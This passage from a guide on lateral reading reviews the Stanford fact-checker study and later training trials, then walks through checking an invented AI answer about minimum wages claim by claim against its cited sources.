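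The study cannot show how much each of these things contributed, because the fact-checkers had all of them. Technical skill alone was not enough, since most of the students opened new tabs easily.

### Why the historians did worse

Although historians routinely ask who wrote a document and why, seven of the ten never took their bearings on the paediatricians' sites, and another did so only after studying the bullying article for four minutes.

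Many of them relied on signs of scholarship. The College's article had an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of ten references, and seven historians commented on the references. Four of the references were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and the Alliance Defense Fund, a conservative Christian legal group. One historian nevertheless said that all ten were to professional journals, and took this as a sign that the information could be trusted. Reading the list carefully would have given a clue to the College's politics.

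The other six references were to real, peer-reviewed journals, but the articles in them did not necessarily support the College's advice. None of the seven historians' published comments mentions opening one of these articles. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, once complained that the College had taken passages from his book out of context to support its views on homosexuality. That citation would have reassured a reader who checked only that Collins was a respected scientist. To find the problem, the reader would have had to check whether his book supported what the College said.

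Students responded to even simpler cues. One found the College's name and logo official enough to trust, and another liked the bullet points and lack of advertisements. A third thought an address ending in .org might mean the site had government funding.

Wineburg and McGrew compare this to the representativeness heuristic, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Tversky and Kahneman described a shy, tidy man called Steve and asked whether he was more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People went by how well he fitted the stereotype of a librarian and ignored how many librarians and farmers there are. Wineburg and McGrew's participants similarly judged the College's site by its resemblance to a medical organisation's site.

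Such cues are easy to copy. Anyone can add an abstract and a list of journal articles to a web page, and the institute behind minimumwage.com had both an .org address and official charity status. An organisation has much less control over what newspapers and other independent sites publish about it. Like these cues, links in an AI answer can impress a rater.

One historian failed at the third task because he looked for a primary document. Historian N opened the Wikipedia article on the lawsuit, ignored the text and followed a reference to the court filing. He spent nearly three of his five minutes reading it, but it never mentioned Welch. He then went to the Students Matter website, recognised the lead lawyer, and could conclude only that the legal team had "deep legal pockets", which the researchers had more or less told him at the start. A court filing is the best evidence of what the pupils'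 lawyers argued, but he could have learned who was paying them at once from a newspaper report.

Historians do not always search this way. In *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew (2021) asked members of the same three groups whether Margaret Sanger, the founder of Planned Parenthood, supported euthanasia, a question closer to historians' usual work. Planned Parenthood provides abortions, so its opponents and defenders both have reasons to write about Sanger. Historians and fact-checkers studied the search results to understand this political context and choose reliable sources, and they looked for authoritative secondary sources. Students instead favoured primary sources and clicked near the top of the results.

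A single quotation from Sanger can easily mislead someone who does not know when she wrote it or what else she wrote. A good historian's account provides that context. Newsrooms prefer primary sources, which is sound for someone who knows which document would settle the question, but a newcomer may need a secondary source to identify it.

McGrew's result also suggests that the historians struggled with the first three tasks partly because of the subject matter. But it may not be independent evidence. The original sessions included a search on a historical question with contemporary political importance, so both papers may describe the same people.

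### How far the results can be trusted

Wineburg described the participants to Stanford News as "the opposite of a random sample". The ten fact-checkers came from respected organisations and cannot represent their whole profession, and neither can the ten historians. Two of the historians, H and S, left pages quickly and worked much like fact-checkers. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, that result would be compatible with about 3% to 56% of all historians working this way. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that small samples exaggerate differences and that a group two or three times as large might have given different results.

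The groups differed in more than profession. The historians' average age was 47 and the fact-checkers' was 34. Most historians still research in printed archives, while fact-checkers work largely on screens. Eight of the ten fact-checkers worked in New York or Washington, and some may already have known of Richard Berman, whose business the New York Times had covered. Prior knowledge is less likely to explain the fact-checkers' results on the first task, because several remarked as they left the College's page that they needed to find out what it was, and one wondered aloud whether it was a splinter group.

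Another problem is that the researchers chose the websites. Two of the three tasks involved an organisation with a misleading name or description, and lateral reading helps most in such cases. Fact-checkers might have gained much less by leaving a plain-looking page by a reliable author. The researchers say the tasks they left out of the paper gave broadly similar results, but they accept that other sites might have led to different ones.

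The scoring favoured people who investigated the publisher. In the second task, someone who never found the institute scored zero, even if they had read the article closely and spotted a flaw in its economics. Nobody had to judge whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment or whether the College's advice on bullying would work. The first two tasks measured how well people did a source check. The third was closer to a claim check, and the fact-checkers' lead was smaller on it.

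The scoring was fairly consistent. McGrew and an assistant who had not helped write the criteria both scored about a quarter of the material and agreed 92% of the time. But McGrew and Wineburg had run the sessions with historians and fact-checkers, so McGrew may well have known whose answers she was scoring.

The time limits also favored people with quick methods. Wineburg and McGrew accept that participants would have reached better conclusions with an hour for each task. They kept the tasks short because people rarely spend long on a web page. Many raters don't spend long on one either. The results are less informative about a magazine checker who has several days. They also predate AI Overviews.

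Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the results of the first two tasks, in which every fact-checker identified the organisation behind the site and most of the others did not. Whether lateral reading caused the difference is less certain. Historians H and S, who did well without being fact-checkers, are evidence that it did, but they may have been better informed than their colleagues. Better evidence comes from trials in which researchers teach lateral reading to some people and compare them with others.

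### Does lateral reading replace argument with reputation?

The American College of Pediatricians replied in November 2017 with *Commentary on a Stanford University Study*. Its primary author, Den Trumbull, called the fact-checkers "opinion checkers". He argued that they had barely looked at the article and had judged the College by what others thought of it. Some of what they found came from the College's opponents, such as the Southern Poverty Law Center and the American Civil Liberties Union. Trumbull praised the historians and students for considering the text and its references, and complained that the Stanford paper had not gone through peer review. The journal *Teachers College Record* later published a version of the paper, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*.

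Part of Trumbull's objection is right, although he had a personal interest in the matter because he had also written the bullying article. A reader who learns that the College opposes homosexuality still does not know whether anti-bullying programmes work better when they focus on particular groups. The paper does not settle this either. Its evidence that gay pupils are bullied more than others is a good reason to look for ways to protect them, but it does not show which kind of programme works.

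Trumbull cited an article stating that two of the most effective programmes promote kindness without singling out any group. If that is correct, it supports his advice, whatever one thinks of the College. A fact-checker would have to check the claim by comparing studies of programmes that single out particular groups with studies of programmes that don't.

The best reply is that the researchers asked participants a different question, namely how far they would trust each site as a source of information about bullying. Participants had five minutes for each site. Nobody can review the research on school bullying in that time, so readers have to rely on someone else's judgment. It is then reasonable to ask whose judgment it is and what other informed people think of their work.

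The historians and students did not test the argument either. Historian M thought the College's article was reliable because a doctor had written it and it cited experts, but she never left the page to check either point. Trumbull credits people like her with examining the evidence, but most of their recorded comments are about how scholarly the article looked. They also relied on reputation, but their information about it came from the College itself.

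The fact-checkers also learned facts that a reader can verify, such as the circumstances of the College's founding and the size of its membership. These help to show whether it speaks for most paediatricians. A reader could learn about the College's politics without consulting its critics. Historian S, for example, reached his view after clicking on a headline from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, about the College's reaction to a court ruling on same-sex marriage.

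Still, a source's reputation is only a guide to how closely to check what it publishes, and a new or obscure author may have no reputation at all. In an interview with Education Week (2021), Wineburg said that lateral reading "isn't a cure-all", and the 2017 paper describes close reading as essential to any good curriculum. He objects to reading a page closely before finding out who wrote it, which can waste the few minutes people have.

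### Choosing what not to read

Checker A reached her verdict after skipping most of the original article, the first four search results and nearly all of the radio story. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) call this kind of skill critical ignoring: choosing what to ignore and where to direct one's limited attention.

They describe three ways of doing it. One is lateral reading. Another, which they call self-nudging, is to remove temptations from one's own digital surroundings. The third is to not respond to malicious people, which denies them the attention they want. The article is a review and an argument for teaching these habits, and Wineburg is one of its authors, so it does not independently confirm the 2017 results.

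The advice on critical ignoring in an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Education is to spend no more than a minute on an unfamiliar website and not to judge it by its "About" page. The next step is to search for the name of the person or organisation behind it and look over all the results before clicking on one.

This works well for deciding whether a source deserves more time, but it is riskier for a support check. Searching the cited page for a name, as Checker A did with the radio story, finds the passage quickly, but a checker who reads only the matching sentence can miss context that changes its meaning. Collins accused the College of leaving out such context when it quoted his book.

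## Whether other people can be taught to check this way

If lateral reading explains why fact-checkers did so well in the Stanford study, teaching it should make other people better at judging unfamiliar pages. Researchers have tested this in schools, colleges and online experiments. Training usually gets more people to search before they make up their minds. It has a smaller effect on how often they are right, and there is little evidence on how long the benefit lasts.

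### What the lessons contain

Mike Caulfield, then at Washington State University Vancouver, turned fact-checkers' habits into a short routine called SIFT:

- **Stop** before reading on or sharing, and ask whether the source is familiar.
- **Investigate the source** by looking up who is behind it.
- **Find better coverage** of the same claim from a publisher with a good reputation.
- **Trace** the claim, quotation or picture to its original context.

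The routine covers checking the source, checking the claim and tracing the claim back to its origin. An earlier version had much the same steps under other names, plus advice to start the search again when stuck and to treat a strong emotional reaction as a reason to check.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a course based on that earlier version. Instructors at an American public university spent three class sessions demonstrating the steps. They showed students how to run a reverse image search, look for a story in Google News and add the word "Wikipedia" to a search for an organisation's name. Two weeks later, students spent another three sessions practising on posts and articles about immigration. They also had three online assignments, one of which was to investigate a photograph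 that supposedly showed a child held in a cage by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

Wineburg's group at Stanford wrote a separate set of lessons called Civic Online Reasoning. In one of them, the teacher first reads the Against Malaria Foundation's website vertically. The .com address, plain design and red donation tabs might put a reader off. Pupils then search for the foundation and find it is a respected British charity that the charity evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective.

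Next, the class looks at a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. Wikipedia describes him as a seller of controversial supplements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him three times about illegal claims for his products. Pupils therefore come to trust one source more and another less, whereas a course that used only bad websites might just teach people to distrust everything. On the worksheet, pupils also explain how they know that the sites they used for checking are trustworthy.

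The Stanford group tested a draft of the lessons on 441 pupils. Scores rose, but there was no untaught group for comparison. After reviewing the pupils' answers and talking with their teachers, Wineburg and colleagues decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and gave more of the time to lateral reading.

### Trials in schools and colleges

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues then tested the revised lessons across an urban school district. High-school teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. The researchers compared 271 pupils in these classes with 228 in ordinary ones. All the pupils took tests before and after, which used the same questions but different web pages.

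The pupils who had the lessons improved significantly more. But the test covered several skills, so the result does not show how many of them had started to read laterally. One task did call for lateral reading. In it, pupils evaluated a climate website that had funding from fossil fuel companies. In other tasks, they had to spot a conflict of interest in an article by the head of eBay, or choose between a well-sourced Wikipedia entry and a student essay on a college website.

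The study of the civics course shows more clearly what students did. Brodsky and colleagues compared 136 students who took the course with 94 who had the usual civics lessons from the same four instructors. Each student worked on four problems before the course and four after it, and could use the internet. The later problems included a clinic's page about treating cancer with baking soda and a true report that a school district had armed its students with rocks. Students rated how far they trusted each item and explained why. An explanation scored 1 if it only reacted to the page itself, 3 if the student had searched but reached the wrong conclusion, and 4 if they had searched and were right.

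Before the course, only 7% of all students got a 4 on any problem. Afterwards, students who had taken it got a 4 on an average of 1.07 of the four problems, compared with 0.03 for the others. They did best on the fake news problems, where 44% got full marks. Only 14% did so on items from an organisation with a stake in the subject, such as a video about coal by the National Mining Association. Readers can quickly find a debunking of a fabricated story by searching, but they still have to decide how much a lobby group's interests matter when its facts may be right.

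This is a large improvement from a low starting point, but 39% of the students who took the course still did not get a single 4. Students who attempted more of the homework did better. The practice may have helped them, but they may also have been more diligent to begin with. Results also differed between the four instructors, even though all of them had been trained and used the same script.

The scoring makes the course look more effective than it would if only correct verdicts counted. Students could not score above 2 unless they searched and said so, even if they judged the page correctly. Those who had just spent six sessions on searching were more likely to know to mention it. The people who designed the lessons also took part in both evaluations, since Caulfield is an author of the college study and Wineburg's group wrote the school lessons.

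A larger Canadian study found similar benefits. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, followed 2,278 middle and high school pupils through a course called CTRL-F. Only 316 of them were in classes that had a control group with the same teacher, so the comparison with untaught pupils includes only those 316 and the 287 pupils in the control groups.

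### Advice compared with payment

A few written tips would be more convenient than a course that takes weeks, if they worked as well. People may also already know how to check but think it isn't worth the trouble. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) tested both ideas in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, using two online experiments with British adults. Each participant saw one Facebook post about a scientific subject and judged whether its claims were valid. They had no time limit and could look things up elsewhere.

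Some participants first saw a pop-up window with tips on lateral reading and click restraint, and typically spent 11 seconds on it. Others were promised double their fee of 70 pence for a correct verdict. In the second experiment, with 3,003 participants, a further group got both the tips and the offer. All the posts in that experiment came from sources that few participants knew.

| Second experiment | Correct verdicts | Median time judging the post |
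|---|---|---|
| No tips or bonus | 64.6% | 33 s |
| Tips | 66.2% | 34 s |
| Bonus | 71.2% | 48 s |
| Tips and bonus | 72.9% | 58 s |

The bonus clearly increased the share of correct verdicts, but the tips on their own did not. The tips had a small effect, of borderline significance, on a finer measure that also counted how sure people were (p = .034, or .052 after allowing for differences between the posts).

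Yet the tips did more than the bonus to get people to use the techniques. Most people still ignored them. In the first experiment, only 20% of those who saw the tips and then a post from an unknown source reported both searching for information and looking past the first results. When the post came from a source they trusted, 6.7% did. With so few people following the tips, the average could not improve much, even if the tips helped everyone who followed them.

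The first experiment also showed how heavily people relied on the publisher's name. Two of the posts, one from BBC News and one from the Daily Mail, covered the same scientific article in similar words. Both made valid claims, but 90.7% of people judged the BBC's post correctly, compared with 77.3% for the Daily Mail's. Many of those who got it wrong had probably checked the source instead of the claim.

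The bonus seems to have worked by getting people to spend more time and effort on the post. Employers can offer a similar bonus only for tasks where they already know the answer, as the researchers did. If the reference answer is wrong, the bonus rewards people for repeating the mistake.

### The average effect of training

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training in judging sources, with 17,120 participants in total. The studies used different tests, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary) and adjusted slightly for small samples.

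The average effect was g = 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.49). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical trained person does better than about 66% of untrained people. That figure would be 50% if training had no effect.

An average of 0.42 does not mean that a new course will achieve 0.42, because the results varied much more than chance alone would explain. Fendt and colleagues therefore also give a prediction interval, which is the range where the result of a similar new study should fall 95% of the time. It combines the variance of the true effects (about 0.14) with the uncertainty in the average (a standard error of 0.04):

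0.42 ± 1.97 × √(0.14 + 0.04²) = 0.42 ± 0.74

Before rounding, this gives the published interval of −0.33 to 1.17. The typical trained person would do worse than about 63% of untrained people at the bottom of that range and better than 88% at the top. The same figures imply that roughly one result in eight would be negative. Anyone who buys or designs a course should therefore test it on their own staff instead of assuming it will have the average effect.

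Lateral reading had the largest average effect of the four approaches in the analysis (g = 0.55), but this estimate comes from only 14 studies. Its confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.75 and its prediction interval from −0.34 to 1.44. The other three approaches, which come mostly from history teaching and reading research, averaged between 0.35 and 0.42. This difference is weak evidence that lateral reading is better. Its p-value is .093, which counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%.

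Across all four approaches, training improved how people searched (an average effect of 0.51) and what they knew about sources (0.52) more than their judgments of whether a source was credible (0.29). Similarly, in the experiments with Facebook posts, tips changed people's methods more than their verdicts. A trained person may search and still misread what they find, or may already have been right without searching.

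Some studies with weak results may be missing. Fendt and colleagues consider this unlikely, and most of their tests support that view. But in one test, the significant results implied that only about 16% of all results should have been significant, with an upper limit of 32%, whereas 51% were. A gap like this usually means that researchers or journals have held back disappointing results. Another method, which corrects for missing studies, lowers the overall average only slightly, to 0.36.

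### The German trial

The newest large test, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), is a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, which corresponds to the source check for AI answers. Another learned to search for evidence about a specific claim, which corresponds to the claim check.

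Both kinds of training slightly improved discernment, the ability to tell trustworthy material from untrustworthy material, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim raised trust in trustworthy ones. Someone who has to approve good answers as well as reject bad ones needs both effects.

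Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the trained groups and the control group. Discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, so the trained groups had not necessarily forgotten what they learned. Taking the first test may have taught people something, or the material may have been easier the second time. The training may still have had a benefit too small to detect, but the trial offers no evidence of a lasting advantage.

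More encouragingly, Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023) found in *Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media* that a brief media literacy lesson still helped people after two weeks. The college civics course can't show how long the benefits last, because its only test afterwards came in week 10 of the semester, about two weeks after the last practice session.

### Why courses show larger gains

The most obvious difference is the amount of practice. The school and college courses gave students six sessions over several weeks, whereas a trial with a national sample usually offers much less. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect of lateral reading courses rises by about 0.10 for every additional 100 minutes, but they did not find the same for other approaches. The extra time may not explain all of the increase, because longer courses may also have had keener teachers or better materials.

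Training may also work better when people can search the open internet. Such training had an average effect of 0.55, against 0.38 for training without any digital technology, although this difference, too, is significant only at the 10% level. Lateral reading is hard to practise on a printed page or a mock website with a few working links, because learners need to see messy search results and decide which to open.

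Another large part of the explanation is probably that the tests resembled the lessons. The average scores and their spread in the college study correspond to an effect of about 1.5 on the scale Fendt and colleagues used, above the top of their prediction interval for lateral reading. But that test gave full marks only to students who used the method they had been taught. In the school district, pupils learned about hidden sponsors from minimumwage.com, the site from the original Stanford study, and were then tested on another website with hidden sponsors. These are fair tests of whether students learned the lesson, but weaker evidence of how they would handle a page that is misleading in some other way.

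How much people can improve also depends on how well they did beforehand. Hardly any of the civics students searched before their course, so nearly all had room to improve. In the first of the Facebook experiments, 78% of people without tips or a bonus already gave the right verdict.

### What this means for people who check all day

None of these trials trained professional fact-checkers or raters. Each person gave one verdict in the Facebook experiments and four in the college test. A rater may work through dozens of answers in a day, so practice could make the habit automatic, or tiredness and time pressure could weaken it. If the effects of training fade from lack of practice, they should fade less in people who check every day than they did in the German public, but no one has tested this.

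Paid adults may also respond better to training than teenagers. In the studies that Fendt and colleagues combined, training worked best for university graduates, with an average effect of 0.78. But that figure comes from only six results, and most participants in the whole analysis were between 10 and 30 years old.

The trials are still useful for deciding what a course should contain. They support several hours of practice on live web pages over a single sheet of tips, and they suggest teaching a few techniques well. They provide almost no guidance on the support check, because participants had to decide whether to trust a page, a picture or a claim, not whether a cited page contained what an answer attributed to it. Fendt and colleagues also left out courses that taught only how to check claims, so their averages apply mainly to the source check.

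An employer would also need to check each person's work after the training, since more than a third of the civics students never reached a correct verdict by searching. Asking people whether they searched is not enough. Before their course, the civics students said they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", but almost none did so in the test. In the second Facebook experiment, between 13% and 22% of those who said they had used the techniques had never left the page.

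## Checking an AI answer step by step

When fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar website, they first find out who runs it, because the owner's interests can affect everything on the site. Knowing that Google or OpenAI built an AI system is little help in judging a particular sentence in its answer, because the answer can combine material from several pages with statements that appear on none of them. The source check therefore applies to the pages the answer cites, and each statement in the answer needs its own claim check.

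Some teaching materials already make this change. The University of Maryland's online module *Assess Content* teaches students that they can't judge an AI answer by its author's credibility, as they usually would, and should look up its claims elsewhere. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson on lateral reading for AI answers. Pupils also practise lateral reading in *AI Chatbot Claims*, a lesson from the Digital Inquiry Group, the successor to Wineburg's group at Stanford.

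An answer's polish is no guide to its accuracy, as Laflen (2026) shows in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*. She asked Google's Gemini for a paper, with real sources, arguing that buildings should no longer have stairs. The result had a clear thesis and three neatly formatted references, to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Safety Council and the World Health Organization (WHO). Only the WHO report existed as cited, and it neither called for removing stairs nor suggested that lifts and ramps could replace them. Reading the paper more closely would not have revealed either problem. Laflen had asked for a one-sided argument, so her example can't show how often such problems occur.

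Laflen also had students compare each of ChatGPT's definitions of electronic-waste terms with three to five others online. Most of ChatGPT's definitions were accurate, but one student found that its definition of "end of use" better fit "end of life". She had known neither term beforehand, and ChatGPT had given no sources, so she found the mistake through a claim check alone.

Caulfield is now revising SIFT for AI. In the original routine, people stopped and then investigated the source. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he moves that second step later and has people first ask the AI system for the evidence for and against a claim. He ran more than a thousand tests, graded by a program he had built, and found that almost any neutral follow-up question led to a better answer. In *Look before you leap*, he adds that before opening any page, people can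 now ask for a particular kind of source, such as medical associations, and even ask whether a journal is respected.

However, the reply to that last question is another AI answer, and in *SIFT for AI* Caulfield also wants people to eventually confirm claims outside the AI system. Follow-up questions are less useful to a rater, who has to judge the answer already on the screen. A better second answer does not make the first one right, though it may mention evidence worth looking for.

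### The example

The procedure is easier to follow with an example. Suppose someone asks what happens when the minimum wage goes up in the United States, and gets this answer in October 2026:

> The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour and has not risen since 2009. Thirty states have a higher minimum. Washington will raise its minimum to $17.73 in January 2027. In 2014, a Big Mac cost 17% more in Denmark than in the United States because of higher labour costs. California raised its minimum wage for fast-food workers to $20 in April 2024, which cut employment in the industry by 2.7%. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would raise the federal minimum to $17 by 2030 and affect about 22 million workers.

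The answer is invented, but the pages it links to are real. Each paragraph has one link, which is meant to support everything in it:

- Current rates: CBS News' *Is your state raising its minimum wage in 2026?*
- Denmark: an article on minimumwage.com, the site from the Stanford study, which Breakstone (2025) reproduces in *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*
- California: the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *California’s fast-food minimum wage is super-sizing job losses*
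- Congress: the Economic Policy Institute's *What does the Raise the Wage Act of 2025 do?*

### Split the answer into claims

The answer makes ten claims in seven sentences. A sentence needs splitting when one part could be true and another false. The Danish sentence gives a 17% price difference and attributes it to labour costs, and a reader could accept the figure but doubt the explanation. The California sentence also needs splitting, because the change in the law is easy to confirm but its effect on jobs is not.

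Each claim also has to make sense on its own. "Washington" here means the state. The minimum wage in Washington, D.C., is $18.40, according to El Cronista's *Confirmed*, so a checker who looked up the city instead would mark a correct figure as false.

Splitting can stop once the pieces would all lead to the same search. The bill's date and its $17 target can stay together, because anyone who finds the bill will find both. The risk is losing a qualifier. Without "in 2014", the Big Mac claim would be about today's prices, and an article from 2014 could not support it.

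A list of claims also can't show what the answer left out. The University of Maryland's module lists omissions among the ways AI answers go wrong. This answer, for example, does not mention research that found no job losses in California. Before searching, a checker can write down what a good answer would have to cover, then compare the AI answer with those notes at the end.

### Rank the claims

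A checker with limited time should start with the claims that are most likely to be false and would matter most if they were.

The person in the example asked about effects, so the job losses in California and the reason for Danish prices come first. Both are claims about causes, which are harder to establish than a wage rate or a date. The federal minimum can wait because it is well known and has not changed for years. Washington's new rate matters less to this question, but it is so recent that an AI system could easily have used an old figure.

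*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores fabricated news articles on qualities that influence which texts fact-checkers examine, including how checkable the claims are, how much harm they could do, how authoritative the sources look and how long a check would take. The researchers warn that convincing fabrications can use up time that checkers need for other things, because they look important and are difficult to resolve. A claim in an AI answer should therefore not get priority for checking just because it mentions a famous university.

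The checker stops when the available time runs out and marks any remaining claims as unchecked, not as true. How much time to allow depends on what the answer is for. Caulfield accepts that people may stop early when they are only curious, but advises them to check further if they plan to share the result, if something depends on it, or if it has made them feel strong emotion.

Three correct wage rates are not evidence that California lost jobs. Starting with easy claims like these is tempting because confirming them feels like progress.

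### Open each link and do the support check

The support check comes before the source check because it is faster and can make the source check unnecessary. If the claim isn't on the page, the page's reliability doesn't matter. The checker searches the page for the number or name in the claim, reads the passage around it and looks at the date. *VerifAI* (2026), which describes a search engine for medical research, uses a program to label claims by whether the cited text supports them, contradicts them or provides no evidence. These labels suit a human checker equally well.

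The CBS News page gives $7.25 as the federal minimum and 2009 as the year of the last increase. It also lists 22 states with increases in 2026 and eight others that are already above $7.25. Together these make thirty states with a higher minimum, a total the page does not state. Counting is a reasonable way to find support, as long as the checker records having done it.

The page does not support the claim about Washington. It gives the state's rate for 2026, $17.13, but not for 2027. The right label is "no evidence", because a different rate for an earlier year does not contradict the claim. The claim is still true. The National Law Review's *Jan. 1, 2027 Minimum Wage Update* and IBTimes UK's *Millions of US Workers Set for 2027 Pay Hike* both give $17.73, and the second attributes the increase to the state's Department of Labor & Industries. Deleting the sentence would remove correct information,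 so the answer needs a new link instead.

The claims about Denmark have the opposite problem. The article on minimumwage.com gives the prices as $5.60 in Denmark and $4.80 in the United States, which is a 17% difference. The article also attributes the difference to labour costs. Both claims therefore pass the support check, even though a lobbying firm runs the site. The remaining two pages also support their claims, so nine of the ten claims pass.

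A checker can stop when they have found the passage and read enough around it to know what it refers to. If a few searches of the page find nothing, they label the claim "no evidence". Some AI search tools save time by displaying the relevant passage beside the claim. But *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) points out that interpreting a claim properly may require more information from the same document.

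Headlines often mislead. El Cronista reported in a headline that 16 states and D.C. would raise their minimum wage on 1 January, but the article put D.C.'s increase in July. Someone who read only the headline in search results would find support for a false claim.

### Take bearings on the publishers

The checker now needs to know who published each page and what they might gain from the claim. Checking CBS News takes seconds because most people already know it. Its list of rates comes from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy organisation, but other publishers report the same rates.

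Minimumwage.com takes longer to check. SourceWatch's *MinimumWage.com* traces the site to Berman and Company, as the fact-checkers in the Stanford study did. SourceWatch is critical of corporate lobbying, so a source with different politics is a useful check. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site, lists Richard Berman as president of both the firm and the Employment Policies Institute, the parent of minimumwage.com. SourceWatch's *Employment Policies Institute* also quotes the institute's tax return, in which the institute reports sharing office space with Berman and Company. Together, these sources are enough to establish the connection.

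The Employment Policies Institute shares the abbreviation EPI with the Economic Policy Institute, which the answer cites for the bill in Congress. Annenberg Classroom's *Employment Policies Institute* warns readers about the similarity and describes the Economic Policy Institute as much older and more liberal. A checker who searched for "EPI minimum wage" could easily attribute one institute's funding or findings to the other.

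The Economic Policy Institute also has a position on the minimum wage, arguing in *Myths vs facts about the minimum wage* that increases do not meaningfully raise prices. The figure of 22 million workers is the institute's own estimate, so the answer should have named the institute in the sentence that gives the figure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which published the page on California, is a free-market think tank that opposes minimum wage increases.

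Once the checker knows who is behind a page and how their interests bear on the claim, more background on them adds little. But a political label alone may not be enough. The Washington Times (2026) called the Employment Policies Institute "conservative" in an article on Virginia's minimum wage. The label is accurate, but it leaves out the firm that runs the institute.

Even a page with no apparent owner or cause may need a closer look. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on pages cited by four AI search engines and classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be right, but there may be nobody behind it who knows the subject.

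People often mistake a verdict on the source for a verdict on the claim. Lobbyists can quote a price correctly, so the site's ownership is not a reason to mark the 17% figure as false. The firm's interest in keeping wages low matters more when judging the explanation, which the answer repeats without mentioning the firm.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a rule for deciding when an answer has wrongly left out such a connection. The checker gives a 1 or a 0 for each of four questions:

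- **I:** Does the source have a relationship with the subject that is relevant to the question?
- **A:** Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- **M:** Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
- **D:** Does the answer disclose the relationship adequately?

The result is I × A × M × (1 − D), which is 1 only if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. For the explanation of Danish prices, the result is 1 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the AI answer left out something important. Adding "according to a site run by a public relations firm that works for restaurants" would change D to 1 and the result to 0. For the 17%, a checker could reasonably set M to 0, because anyone can confirm a price, no matter who published it.

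If the checker can't answer one of the questions, the result is "unresolved", so a failed search for a connection doesn't count as proof that the source is independent. Zhou and colleagues have tested only whether their software applies the rule correctly to made-up records. They have not yet tested whether different people would agree on the four answers, and M in particular leaves room for disagreement.

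### Trace upstream

Both claims about Denmark originated outside minimumwage.com. Its article credits the prices to a New York Times report from the same week, so the checker opens that report next. If the prices are there, the answer can cite the Times instead of a lobbyist's copy.

Minimumwage.com also attributes the explanation to the Times. The checker should see whether the reporters wrote it or the site added it. Even if the reporters did, comparing one product in two countries can't show how much of the difference comes from wages, because taxes, rents and other costs may differ too.

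For California, the Competitive Enterprise Institute took its 2.7% from a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research had published that month. Economists revise working papers, and the current summary of *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* has different numbers. After one year, the median estimate was a fall of 3% in one set of employment records and 1.5% in another. After two years, both showed a fall of about 3.5%. All these figures are relative to what the researchers think would have happened without the increase. The answer's 2.7% matches the page it cites, but it is out of date and doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the data.

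AI systems often link to a page about a study instead of the study itself. When Caulfield had a class examine a story that chocolate improves memory, the AI system linked to a news site, which linked to the journal article. Anyone who stopped at the news site would have missed that the article's summary mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate.

The checker traces the claim back to the document, dataset or person that produced it, using the latest version of any document or dataset. If a paywall or a dead link stops them, they record the last page they reached. The usual mistake is to stop at the first page that looks official or scholarly.

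### Find a second source that does not depend on the first

Several pages can agree because they all copied the same source. Suppose the answer had also claimed that California's law cost restaurant workers $4,000 a year. California Globe, The Post Millennial and Reason have all published that figure, and all three credit the Employment Policies Institute. According to Reason, the institute based it on fast-food employees' median working week, which was 40 hours before the law and 35 afterwards. Five hours a week for 50 weeks at the old minimum wage of $16 an hour comes to $4,000.

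The three articles therefore count as one source, which comes from the same firm as minimumwage.com. They disagree about who lost the hours, since the other two describe non-tipped restaurant workers. The calculation also assumes that the new law caused the whole change.

An official web address does not guarantee independence. Senate Budget Committee Republican staff once published a table of estimated job losses by state if the minimum wage rose. According to a note under the table, the Employment Policies Institute prepared the estimates, and the method is available on minimumwage.com. A checker who used the Senate page to confirm a claim on minimumwage.com would not have found an independent source.

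To find out whether two sources are independent, the checker compares who did the work and what data they used. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a brief estimating California job losses at 3.2% and 3.6%. The brief describes the same research as the working paper, so it adds no independent support. Reason (2025) puts the resulting figure of 18,000 lost jobs beside the Employment Policies Institute's estimate of 15,988. These are separate calculations, but the Employment Policies Institute used data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also produces one of the two sets of records in the working paper, so some of the agreement may come from the shared data.

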